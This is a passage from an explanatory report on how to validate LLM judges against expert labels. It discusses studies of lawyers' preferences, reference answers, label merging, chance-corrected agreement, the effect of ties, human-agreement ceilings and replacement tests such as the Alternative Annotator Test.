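Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers do better by comparing two answers or by scoring each one against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The 30 tasks, which included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and outlining a reply brief, came from a private collection compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven came from two large US firms through their pro bono programmes, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40.

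These tasks have no answer key, so the researchers created the quality differences themselves. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by changing how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance the prompt asked for. As a check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. With some other ways of creating the levels, it preferred the higher-level answer in up to 90% of pairs, but the researchers rejected them because the comparisons might have been too easy.

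Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between comparing answers and scoring them with a rubric, never doing both on the same task. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw one answer from each level and picked the better one in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored all three answers.

| | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
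| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Intended order recovered | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The second row shows the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it a higher rubric score. A pair with equal rubric scores counts as half. The 12.7-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points.

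The third row looks much stronger than the second because pooling votes cancels out individual errors. Each comparison of two levels on a task had about 17 votes. If each vote is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. In the study, pooled preferences put the two levels in the intended order in 82 of 90 cases, or 91%. The 0.908 is therefore a fair guide to how well many lawyers judge together, but the 66.9% applies to a test set with one label per pair.

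More rubric scores would not have helped in the same way, because the rubrics barely separated the levels. On a single criterion, answers from different levels received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 84 criteria, 67 did match one of the six qualities that the prompts had varied, mostly completeness. But a criterion that awards a point for mentioning an issue cannot distinguish a thorough treatment from a passing mention. The rubrics also all came from one company, and better ones might separate the levels more clearly.

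The lawyers matched the majority of their peers on 66.2% of comparisons, but two individual lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate expected if each lawyer independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%). The lawyers therefore seem to have shared little beyond a general preference for the higher level. However, they nearly always read different versions of the answers, so two lawyers might have agreed more often on identical texts.

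### How much of the result was length

In this study, the answer from the higher quality level was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and the excellent answer was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answers stayed the same, but Claude rewrote each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time after it.

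The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part for everything else, Q. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%.

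This removes most of the evidence that comparisons measure legal quality better than rubrics do. If the same share applies to the whole study, only about 6 of the 16.9 points above chance remain, so the lawyers' rate would be about 56% with length balanced, against 54% for the rubrics. The rubrics' own small lead over chance may also be partly due to length, but the follow-up did not test the rubrics.

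A longer memo may cover an exception that the shorter one missed, so the lawyers were not necessarily biased. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers by adding useful analysis, in which case the assumption fails. The original data also give little sign that the lawyers simply preferred longer answers, since they chose the longer one about as often when the difference was under 340 words (64.0%) as when it was over 960 (65.7%).

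The speed of the comparisons is another reason for caution. Half took less than two minutes, enough time to read perhaps 500 words, while in the median pair one answer was about 600 words longer than the other. Each answer appeared in two of the three comparisons, so the lawyers did not always start afresh, but many must have skimmed. The faster half of the judgments matched the intended order 64.9% of the time, and the slower half 70.8%. If skimmers had simply picked the longer answer, the faster half would have matched more often than the slower half.

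Several LLM judges seem to beat the lawyers on this test. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended answer 89.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.0%, compared with only 59.9% for GPT-5.4. These figures are weak evidence of legal judgement because length is so closely tied to the intended order, and the Claude judge was also grading the work of a closely related model. The figures measure agreement with the intended order, not with the lawyers. If the errors of Claude Opus 4.8 were unrelated to the lawyers' errors, it would agree with an individual lawyer on only about 63% of pairs.

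### Giving the judge an expert's answer

Experts can also write a reference answer for both the labellers and the judge to consult. Krumdick and colleagues built the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench) to find out how much this helps the judge. Their analysts wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, for example on how a two-year telephone lease appears in a company's accounts. Each question and solution took about an hour to write and check. Six models then answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure".

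The researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones and asked five LLM judges to pick the correct one. For each judge, they separated the questions it had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
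|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, agreement was much lower on questions that the judge could not answer. Using an expert's solution as the reference restored most of the lost agreement, but using the judge's own solution did not. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

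Experts can save time by checking reference solutions written by a model instead of writing their own, but they cannot skip the check. In a further test on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa averaged 0.69 with the human solutions, 0.61 with GPT-4o's solutions and 0.46 with no solution. It was only 0.21 with solutions that people had deliberately made wrong. The researchers also found that 15 of the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with those 40 MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

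Part of the improvement comes from the study's design. The experts who graded the answers had the same reference as the judge and were told to treat it as correct, so the judge will tend to agree with them even where the reference is wrong. Such errors are rare because the references were checked, but the kappa of 0.83 still measures agreement with experts who followed a shared solution. Experts working from memory might agree with the judge less.

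All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the best, GPT-4o, answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. Current models would answer many more, so a missing reference would do less harm on these questions. The weakness probably remains on questions too hard for the judge, and testers increasingly need such questions to compare the newest models.

### Merging several labels

When several people label a pair, the builder has to turn their answers into one label or find a way to do without one.

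| Study | Labels per item | How the researchers merged them | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 3 for each piece of model work | No merging; they averaged the results | 12 of 220 tasks that the automated grader could not handle |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | No merging | Ties |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 for almost every pair | They pooled votes on the same two quality levels | No preferences |
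| Krumdick and colleagues | 3 | Majority | 14% of answers, with no majority or a majority of "not sure" |
| Wang and colleagues | Usually 3 to 5 | Average of the three closest | About three in ten pairs |
| Casu and colleagues | 6 | No merging; they scored judges against each person | One annotator |

A majority vote is simple and works well when the labellers make unrelated mistakes, but it does badly when one person notices an error that the others missed. Discussion can fix that, and Goldfarb and colleagues use a form of it. When their experts disagree, a senior expert settles the label. If the disagreement seems deep but reasonable, they ask a larger group, and take a majority vote if that group cannot agree. They also treat repeated disagreement over a criterion as a sign that its wording is unclear, and rewrite it.

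The drawback is that a settled label can reflect the view of the most senior or persuasive person, yet it looks as certain as one that everyone chose from the start. Scoring the judge against each expert separately avoids this. If the experts split 3 to 2 on a pair, the judge can match at most three of the five labels, so the score reflects how much the experts agree. Whichever method builders choose, they should publish the individual labels, because nobody can calculate human-human agreement from the merged ones.

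### Removing disputed pairs and annotators

Wang and colleagues recorded each preference as a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without a zero. To clean the labels, they kept the three closest to one another for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be reduced to −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair would be dropped. Finally, they dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, although a majority vote would have kept that pair.

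Agreement among the annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data. But some of the rise is automatic, as it is when a builder keeps only the pairs on which a panel of LLM judges agrees. If four people labelled each pair by tossing a coin, and the builder kept three matching labels where there were at least three and dropped the other pairs, 62.5% of the pairs would remain, with perfect agreement.

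The cleaning made sense because the pairs were meant for training, and a reward model learns little from a pair whose label could as easily have gone the other way. In a test set, the same step changes what is measured.

A simple example shows both effects. Suppose half of the pairs are clear and half are close, and each expert picks the better answer 90% of the time on clear pairs and 60% of the time on close ones. Three experts label each pair. The judge is exactly as accurate as one expert, so it is right on 75% of all pairs.

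| | Majority label, all pairs | Only pairs with unanimous experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs kept | 100% | 50.5% |
| Share of kept pairs that are clear | 50% | 72% |
| Agreement between two experts | 67% | 100% |
| Judge's agreement with the label | 70% | 80% |

Wrong labels lower the judge's figure in the first column, and easy pairs raise it in the second. The judge is as good as any of the experts, but the second column makes it look worse, because it shows perfect agreement among the experts and a figure 20 points lower for the judge.

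The argument for removing disputed items is strongest when the question has a right answer and the labellers could not agree on it. The answers that Krumdick and colleagues left out are of this kind, and including them would have meant scoring judges against a guess. The argument is weaker for preferences, where two competent people may disagree because they value different things. Dropping those pairs hides that the experts share no view for a judge to match.

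Casu and colleagues compared ordinary LLM judges, which write one word after another, with diffusion models, which fill in a whole block of text and refine it. Six colleagues labelled 120 pairs. One agreed with the other five less (0.49) than those five agreed with each other (0.56), so the researchers left out that person's labels instead of removing pairs.

A careless expert adds noise, and low agreement with the other experts is one of the few ways to detect it. But someone in any group always agrees least with the rest, and removing that person raises agreement among the others. A gap of this size on 120 pairs could come from carelessness, an unusual but defensible standard, or partly from chance. If the outlier is the only one who checks the facts, removing them makes the labels worse.

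There are better reasons to drop a labeller than disagreement alone, such as wrong verdicts on pairs with known answers or inconsistent verdicts on pairs shown again later. Zhao and colleagues showed their researchers some pairs again after at least two weeks. The researchers gave the same verdict as before on 94% of answers, which a careless labeller would be unlikely to do.

Casu and colleagues checked whether removing one annotator affected the ranking of the judges. They ranked the judges using five annotators, all six, and a majority label, counting only pairs where both the judge and the annotator picked a winner. DiffusionGemma came first each time, but the order of the judges in the middle of the ranking changed.

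### Automated graders against professionals

Two studies compare a judge with experts on professional work and report how often the experts agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to compare a model's work with a human's, and each comparison took over an hour. The researchers also built an automated grader on GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement in both figures, so a grader that always called a tie would score at least 50%.

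The 5-point shortfall is an average over models of very different quality. Both figures were highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. The grader agreed less with the professionals when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers link to models' tendency to favour their own answers. A company that used this grader to compare its new model with a rival's would be using it where it is least reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the grader as a full substitute for professionals.

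Zhao and colleagues built SciArena-Eval from 2,000 of their researchers' votes, 500 from each of four broad fields. The best judge they tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the votes on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 57.5% for Llama-4-Maverick. A second researcher with a closely related background labelled 400 of the collected examples and agreed with the first on 82% of them.

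The GPT-5 judges have similar agreement figures in the two studies, but the judge is about 19 points behind the experts in SciArena and about 5 points behind in the other study. Most of this difference arises because the experts in SciArena agree with one another more often. The studies also score ties differently, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. All these judges are from 2025, and their figures don't establish a limit on what current models can do.

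### When experts add something over crowd workers

The clearest example is the effect of citations. Zhao and colleagues estimated how features of an answer affected their researchers' votes. Citations that supported the text made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely (−0.154). On Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, supporting and irrelevant citations helped almost equally (0.29 and 0.27). A test based only on the public's votes would therefore not penalize a judge for rewarding citations that do not support the answer. The two sites also have different questions and models, but those differences alone can't easily explain why irrelevant citations hurt an answer on one site and helped it on the other.

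Length also affected the researchers' votes less than it affects votes on Chatbot Arena, with coefficients of 0.141 and 0.25 respectively, so expertise seems to weaken the preference for longer answers. Both the researchers and the lawyers still favoured longer answers.

Judges can also look better when tested against non-experts. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets with human labels. Where people had given graded scores, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. However, the two groups mostly scored different datasets, so the expert tasks may have been harder. On DICES-350, a safety dataset labelled by both groups, the choice of labellers made almost no difference, with GPT-4o's kappa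 at −0.20 for the experts and −0.22 for the crowd.

Labels from more experienced experts are not always closer to what the builder intended. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers with four to seven years of practice picked the higher-level answer 74% of the time, while those with 20 or more years picked it 56% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or less patient with the task. Without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell which group gave the better labels.

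Goldfarb and colleagues use a criterion from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable where a field has stable patterns and the expert has practised with feedback. Both conditions hold for a doctor who often learns whether a diagnosis was right, but not for long-range political forecasting, where an expert's preference between two answers may deserve little more weight than anyone else's.

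For everyday requests, ordinary annotators can be enough if several of them label each pair. Wang and colleagues used annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI, and a reward model trained on the results ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench in October 2024. Experts are much more expensive. The lawyers' 242 hours on the legal tasks would have cost about $48,500 at the rates the researchers assumed. If a question has a checkable answer, a builder with a small budget may get more from experts by having them verify a reference solution, because that solution can be used to check every answer to the question. But when the goal is to measure the experts' own preferences, as with the legal memos, the builder has to pay for several independent labels for each pair.

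## What an agreement rate means: chance, ties and disagreement among experts

A judge that agrees with experts on 80% of pairs may be excellent or mediocre. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right when there are two possible labels, and leaving out ties can raise the rate by nearly 20 points. When the experts disagree with each other, no judge can match all of them. Several statistics address these problems, but they are easy to misread.

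### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did.

In an invented test, an expert and an LLM judge each label 100 pairs as A, B or a tie:

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
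|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: A | 34 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| Expert: B | 6 | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| Expert: tie | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The expert and the judge agree on 68 of 100 pairs. The expert chooses A 40% of the time and the judge 50%, so by chance both would choose A on 20% of pairs. Both would also choose B on 20% by chance. The judge never calls a tie, so the total agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 40%. Kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47.

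Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.32 in the example. D_e is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 labels, which is 0.588. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.32 / 0.588 = 0.46, close to kappa. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing labels and with ordered scales, where confusing "much better" with "slightly better" can count as a small disagreement. Fleiss' kappa is another common extension to several raters.

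For preference pairs without ties, shown in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement rate. Agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of 0.80. Guessing has an expected kappa of zero, which helps when comparing tests with different numbers of labels, but converting agreement to kappa doesn't change how the judges rank.

Kappa can fail completely if the order of the answers is not random. *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, describes such a case in RewardBench. The standard code for testing LLM judges puts every preferred answer first, so the human label is always A. A judge that is right on 95% of pairs therefore chooses A 95% of the time, expected agreement is also 95%, and kappa is zero. Kappa is zero for every other judge too, however accurate. When the researchers randomised the order, the same test gave kappas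 between 0.62 and 0.90.

### Ties and the denominator

On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties left out. These figures are for answers to the first question of each conversation. For the follow-up question they were 67% and 82%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened in the 721 comparisons behind the 63%:

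| Two people's votes | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 388 | 54% |
| Both a tie | 66 | 9% |
| One a tie, the other a winner | 176 | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 91 | 13% |

The first two rows add up to 63%. If every comparison with a tie is left out, only the first and last rows remain, and the agreement rate is 388 out of 479, or 81%. About two-thirds of the disagreements were between a tie and a winner, close to the share that Casu and colleagues found among their annotators.

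Correcting for chance doesn't remove the gap between the figures with and without ties. About 21% of the individual votes were ties. If the rest were split evenly between the two answers, chance agreement with ties is about 35%, and kappa is 0.43 with ties and 0.62 without.

Leaving out ties is a bigger problem when the judge can call them too. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie, and their second calculation dropped a pair if either the person or the judge had a tie. A judge that wavers on hard pairs therefore removes those pairs from its own test. Their results on about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes show how much this matters:

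| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 (63%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 (51%) |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 (48%) |

GPT-4's agreement rate is 3 points higher than Claude's when ties are excluded and 11 points higher when they are included. GPT-4 picked the same winner as the voter about 1,690 times, and Claude did so about 1,240 times. For someone who needs a verdict on every pair, the figures that exclude ties make Claude look much better than it is.

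### An 85% agreement rate and a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, giving the example of a judge with 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute this to MT-Bench's three balanced labels, which make chance agreement about one third.

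The formula gives a different answer. With chance at one third,

κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

The gap should be about 7 points, not 37. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which is impossible with roughly balanced labels.

The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues state that their raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties, but they mention no such exclusion for kappa. In the invented table above, the judge agrees with the expert on 68 of the 80 pairs that the expert didn't call ties, or 85%, while kappa over all 100 pairs, ties included, is 0.47.

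More generally, suppose people call a share t of the pairs a tie, the judge never does, and the judge agrees with people on a share p of the rest. If A and B are equally common, then

κ = (2p − 1)(1 − t) / (1 + t)

The human votes on MT-Bench suggest that t is about 0.22. With p = 0.85, this gives a kappa of 0.45, and a judge that correctly identified a few ties would score slightly higher. The RewardBench results support the same explanation, since that test has no human ties and all 21 kappas are within 0.05 of 2p − 1. JudgeBench has no human ties either, and its kappas are within about 0.09 of 2p − 1, which is a looser fit than on RewardBench but still far better than on MT-Bench.

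Most of the 34 to 41 points therefore comes from changing the denominator rather than from chance. The judges miss nearly all the human ties, which matters if the task includes recognising equally good answers. But a kappa of 0.48 doesn't indicate a poor judge on this test, because the people who voted had kappas with one another of about 0.43 on first questions and 0.49 on follow-ups, by the calculation above. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51.

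Norman and colleagues recommend making kappa the headline figure. This would help readers compare tests with different labels, but a more useful first step is to state how many pairs the agreement rate covers and how the test handled human ties, judge ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. Kappa and the agreement rate are both hard to interpret without these details, and readers who have them can usually calculate kappa themselves.

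### Whether human-human agreement is a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between humans as the highest score a judge can reach. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this claim about long AI-written research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports and had each pair labelled by three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428.

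Lv and colleagues describe 71.4% as a "practical upper bound" for a model trained on these labels. They trained such a model to write a rubric for each question, and an LLM then used the rubric to score the two reports. The LLM chose the preferred report in 65.7% of the test pairs, which they say closes most of the gap to the upper bound.

A simple model shows why the ceiling is higher. Suppose that one report in each pair is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

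q² + (1 − q)² = 0.714

which gives q = 0.83. A perfect judge would therefore match a single expert on 83% of pairs. Two experts agree less often because either of them can make a mistake, while the perfect judge makes none.

The label in this dataset is the majority vote of three experts, which is more accurate than one vote. The majority is right if all three experts are right or exactly two are:

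q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.92

| Compared with | One expert | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 83% | 92% |
| Another expert | 71% | 78% |
| The model of Lv and colleagues | not reported | 65.7% |

Lv and colleagues scored their model against majority labels, so its accuracy should be compared with the figures in the last column. It is about 12 points below another expert's and 26 below a perfect judge's, not 6 points below the ceiling. With about 565 test pairs, the margin of error is 4 points, which is too small to change the conclusion.

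In the MT-Bench data, too, the judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. On first questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 matched people 85% of the time, while two individuals matched each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that chooses A matches two of the three people. They give a separate upper bound, the rate at which individuals match the majority of human votes, which is 90% on the same basis. In the PowerPoint study by Fan and colleagues, the judge also matched people more often than they matched each other.

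### What the ceiling depends on

The 83% and 92% figures rest on strong assumptions, including that experts are equally reliable on every pair. In practice, experts are less reliable on close pairs than on clear ones, which lowers the ceiling.

Calculating the limits does not require assuming that one report is really better. For any pair of reports, let s be the share of all suitable experts who prefer the more popular one. Two experts chosen at random agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², and a judge that always picks the more popular report matches a random expert with probability s. The judge's probability is always at least as high, and the two are equal only when the experts all agree (s = 1) or are evenly split (s = 1/2).

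At one extreme, experts would agree on 43% of the pairs in the research-report study and split evenly on the other 57%. That also produces 71.4% agreement, and the best possible judge would match an expert on 71.4% of pairs too. At the other extreme, s is 0.83 for every pair, and the best possible judge would match an expert on 83% of pairs. The ceiling against a single expert is somewhere between these two figures, and the ceiling against a majority of three is between 71% and 92%. Human-human agreement is therefore the lowest possible ceiling. The claim by Lv and colleagues could be right only at the first extreme, where no pair has a mild majority.

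Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, since an obviously weak report would teach their model little, so many pairs in this study were probably close. But the percentage of unanimous votes can't show how many pairs were so close that experts effectively chose at random. With three votes and two labels, that percentage can be calculated from pairwise agreement alone, whatever the mixture of clear and close pairs. Estimating the mixture takes more votes per pair. With ten experts, for example, a close pair might split 5–5 and a clearer one 8–2.

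The model also assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If most of them favour longer reports, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. A judge with the same bias could then score higher than a judge that is always right.

The experts may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose two-thirds of them value thoroughness and one-third value brevity, and the two groups prefer different reports in 64% of pairs. Even if nobody makes a mistake, two random experts agree on only 72% of pairs, almost the same as in the study. A judge that always favours thoroughness matches 79% of all votes, which is the weighted average of 100% agreement with the larger group and 36% with the smaller one. Recruiting more experts from the smaller group would lower that average without any change in the judge.

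Testers can show experts some pairs again later to find out, in part, whether they disagree because of mistakes or because they hold different standards. Experts would agree with themselves no more often than with each other if all their disagreement came from independent mistakes, but would nearly always repeat their own verdicts if it came from stable standards. The researchers who judged pairs for SciArena agreed with their own earlier verdicts 94% of the time and with a second researcher 82% of the time. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from stable differences in standards, although some of them may have remembered their first answer.

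In the research-report study, agreement was higher for law and regulation (kappa 0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Experts may have had more varied tastes in the arts, or the arts reports may have been closer in quality.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Human-human agreement is still useful as a comparison. If a judge fits a group of experts as well as one of its members does, it may be reasonable to use the judge in place of another expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test:

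1. Have at least three people label a random sample of items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person set aside.
3. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count for both. The results are the two advantage probabilities.
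4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's advantage probability. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's probability is significantly above the result.
5. Repeat this for every person, with stricter significance thresholds to allow for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge agrees with the remaining experts more than the excluded expert does on 12 of 100 pairs, less on 20, and equally on 68. The judge's advantage probability is (12 + 68) / 100 = 80%, and the expert's is 88%. With ε = 0.2, the judge has to exceed 88% minus 20 points, or 68%. It does so by 12 points, which is about 2.1 standard errors and gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the result is the same for all three experts, the judge passes even after the correction. With ε = 0.1, the judge fails because it exceeds the 78% threshold by only 2 points.

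In this example the judge fits the group worse than any of the experts do, and it still passes. The test is designed to allow this because, Calderon and colleagues argue, a judge is so much cheaper and faster than a person that it may be the better choice even if slightly worse. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. When they varied ε, nearly every model failed on almost every dataset at values below 0.05, and nearly every model passed at values above 0.3.

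The choice of ε therefore decides many results, but it combines how good the judge is with how much quality someone would give up to save money, and these questions are better kept apart. ε is also set to give the judge the most leeway when it replaces an expert. That makes sense because experts are expensive, but their errors are often expensive too, and Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to justify a different value. Reporting the judge's result at several values of ε would let readers decide for themselves how much quality to trade for savings.

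Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts. In the dataset of skin lesion photographs, all the models tested passed for features of colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge that passes on one criterion may fail on another, so testers need to check each criterion separately.

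None of the six models passed on MT-Bench with an ordinary prompt, even with ε = 0.2. Failing this test is weak evidence that a judge is worse than a person, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. The test used only 120 of the comparisons, with about 82 per expert. Most had labels from just two people, so setting one person aside usually left a single vote to match. With so few comparisons, a judge 10 points behind the expert can easily fail despite the 20-point allowance. For example, if only the judge or only the expert matches the remaining vote on 40% of items, the p-value is about 0.08.

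Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority label, so a judge that notices an error only one expert saw will lose points for it. They suggest giving more weight to particular experts or labels when minority views matter, as in detecting hate speech, but someone has to choose those weights.

A judge can also pass because the labels are skewed. In one set of news summaries, people gave 89% the top score for consistency with the source article. A judge that gave every summary the top score would pass, because it would do as well as the excluded person on most items. Kappa corrects for this kind of agreement, and Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives rare labels more weight. Skew matters much less for preference pairs in random order, because neither position wins much more often than the other.

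The original test works best when the same people label every item. Many preference test sets rotate a larger pool of experts, as Lv and colleagues did. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one human label with the judge's. The judge passes only if there is statistical evidence that agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully worse than within the all-human ones, so an inconclusive result counts as a fail. About 100 items were often sufficient. In simulations, where the researchers knew whether the judge was better than the people, this method made more correct decisions than existing tests.

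### The Judge's Verdict procedure

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) ask whether an LLM judge would stand out in a group of human raters. Three professionals scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer, and 54 LLM judges did the same task. The study did not use preference pairs.

In the first step, a judge's scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. This removes judges that can't tell good answers from bad ones, but a judge can have a high correlation while scoring every answer too low. The second step therefore uses kappa. The researchers average the judge's kappas with the three people and compare the result with the kappas between the people:

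z = (judge's average kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

They call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. Of those 27, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

The standard deviation is the weak point, because three people give only three human kappas, and their spread depends heavily on which people took part. If the kappas are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the standard deviation is 0.016, and a judge with a kappa of 0.77 gets a z of −1.8 and fails. If they are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the mean is unchanged, but the same judge gets a z of −0.7 and passes. Solving this would take more people rather than more scored answers. The Alternative Annotator Test avoids the problem by measuring uncertainty across items, although three people are still too few to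 show much about experts in general.

The published z-scores are also hard to reproduce. The mean human kappa is 0.801, and Qwen3-30B has a kappa of 0.780 but a z of only −0.04, which would require a standard deviation of about 0.5. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but their formula for that average uses only the human scores.

They suggest that the super-consistent judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may be ignoring subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree. The ceiling argument makes the result less surprising, because if people sometimes make random errors, any sufficiently accurate judge will agree with them more than they agree with each other.

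We can estimate how far these judges are from perfect with a simple model that Calderon and colleagues use in their simulations. In this model, a person gives the true label with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks a label at random according to how common each is. Kappa is then (1 − η)² between two people and 1 − η between a person and a perfect judge. If the human kappa is 0.80, a perfect judge would get √0.80 ≈ 0.89. The best judge in the study, Mixtral 8x22B, got 0.813, so "super-consistent" describes a very small lead over the human average.

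The first step is much less useful for preference pairs, because a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low still ranks the two answers in a pair correctly. The comparison in the second step still matters, but human kappas on preferences are usually much lower than 0.80, which makes beating another person a much easier standard.

### Pairs with more than one defensible label

All these methods ask each expert for one label and treat a different label from the judge as a disagreement, but sometimes more than one label is defensible. A short legal memo may be better for a client who needs a quick decision, and a long one may be better for the lawyer who has to argue the case. If the instructions don't specify the reader, an expert can reasonably choose either. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-judge under rating indeterminacy*.

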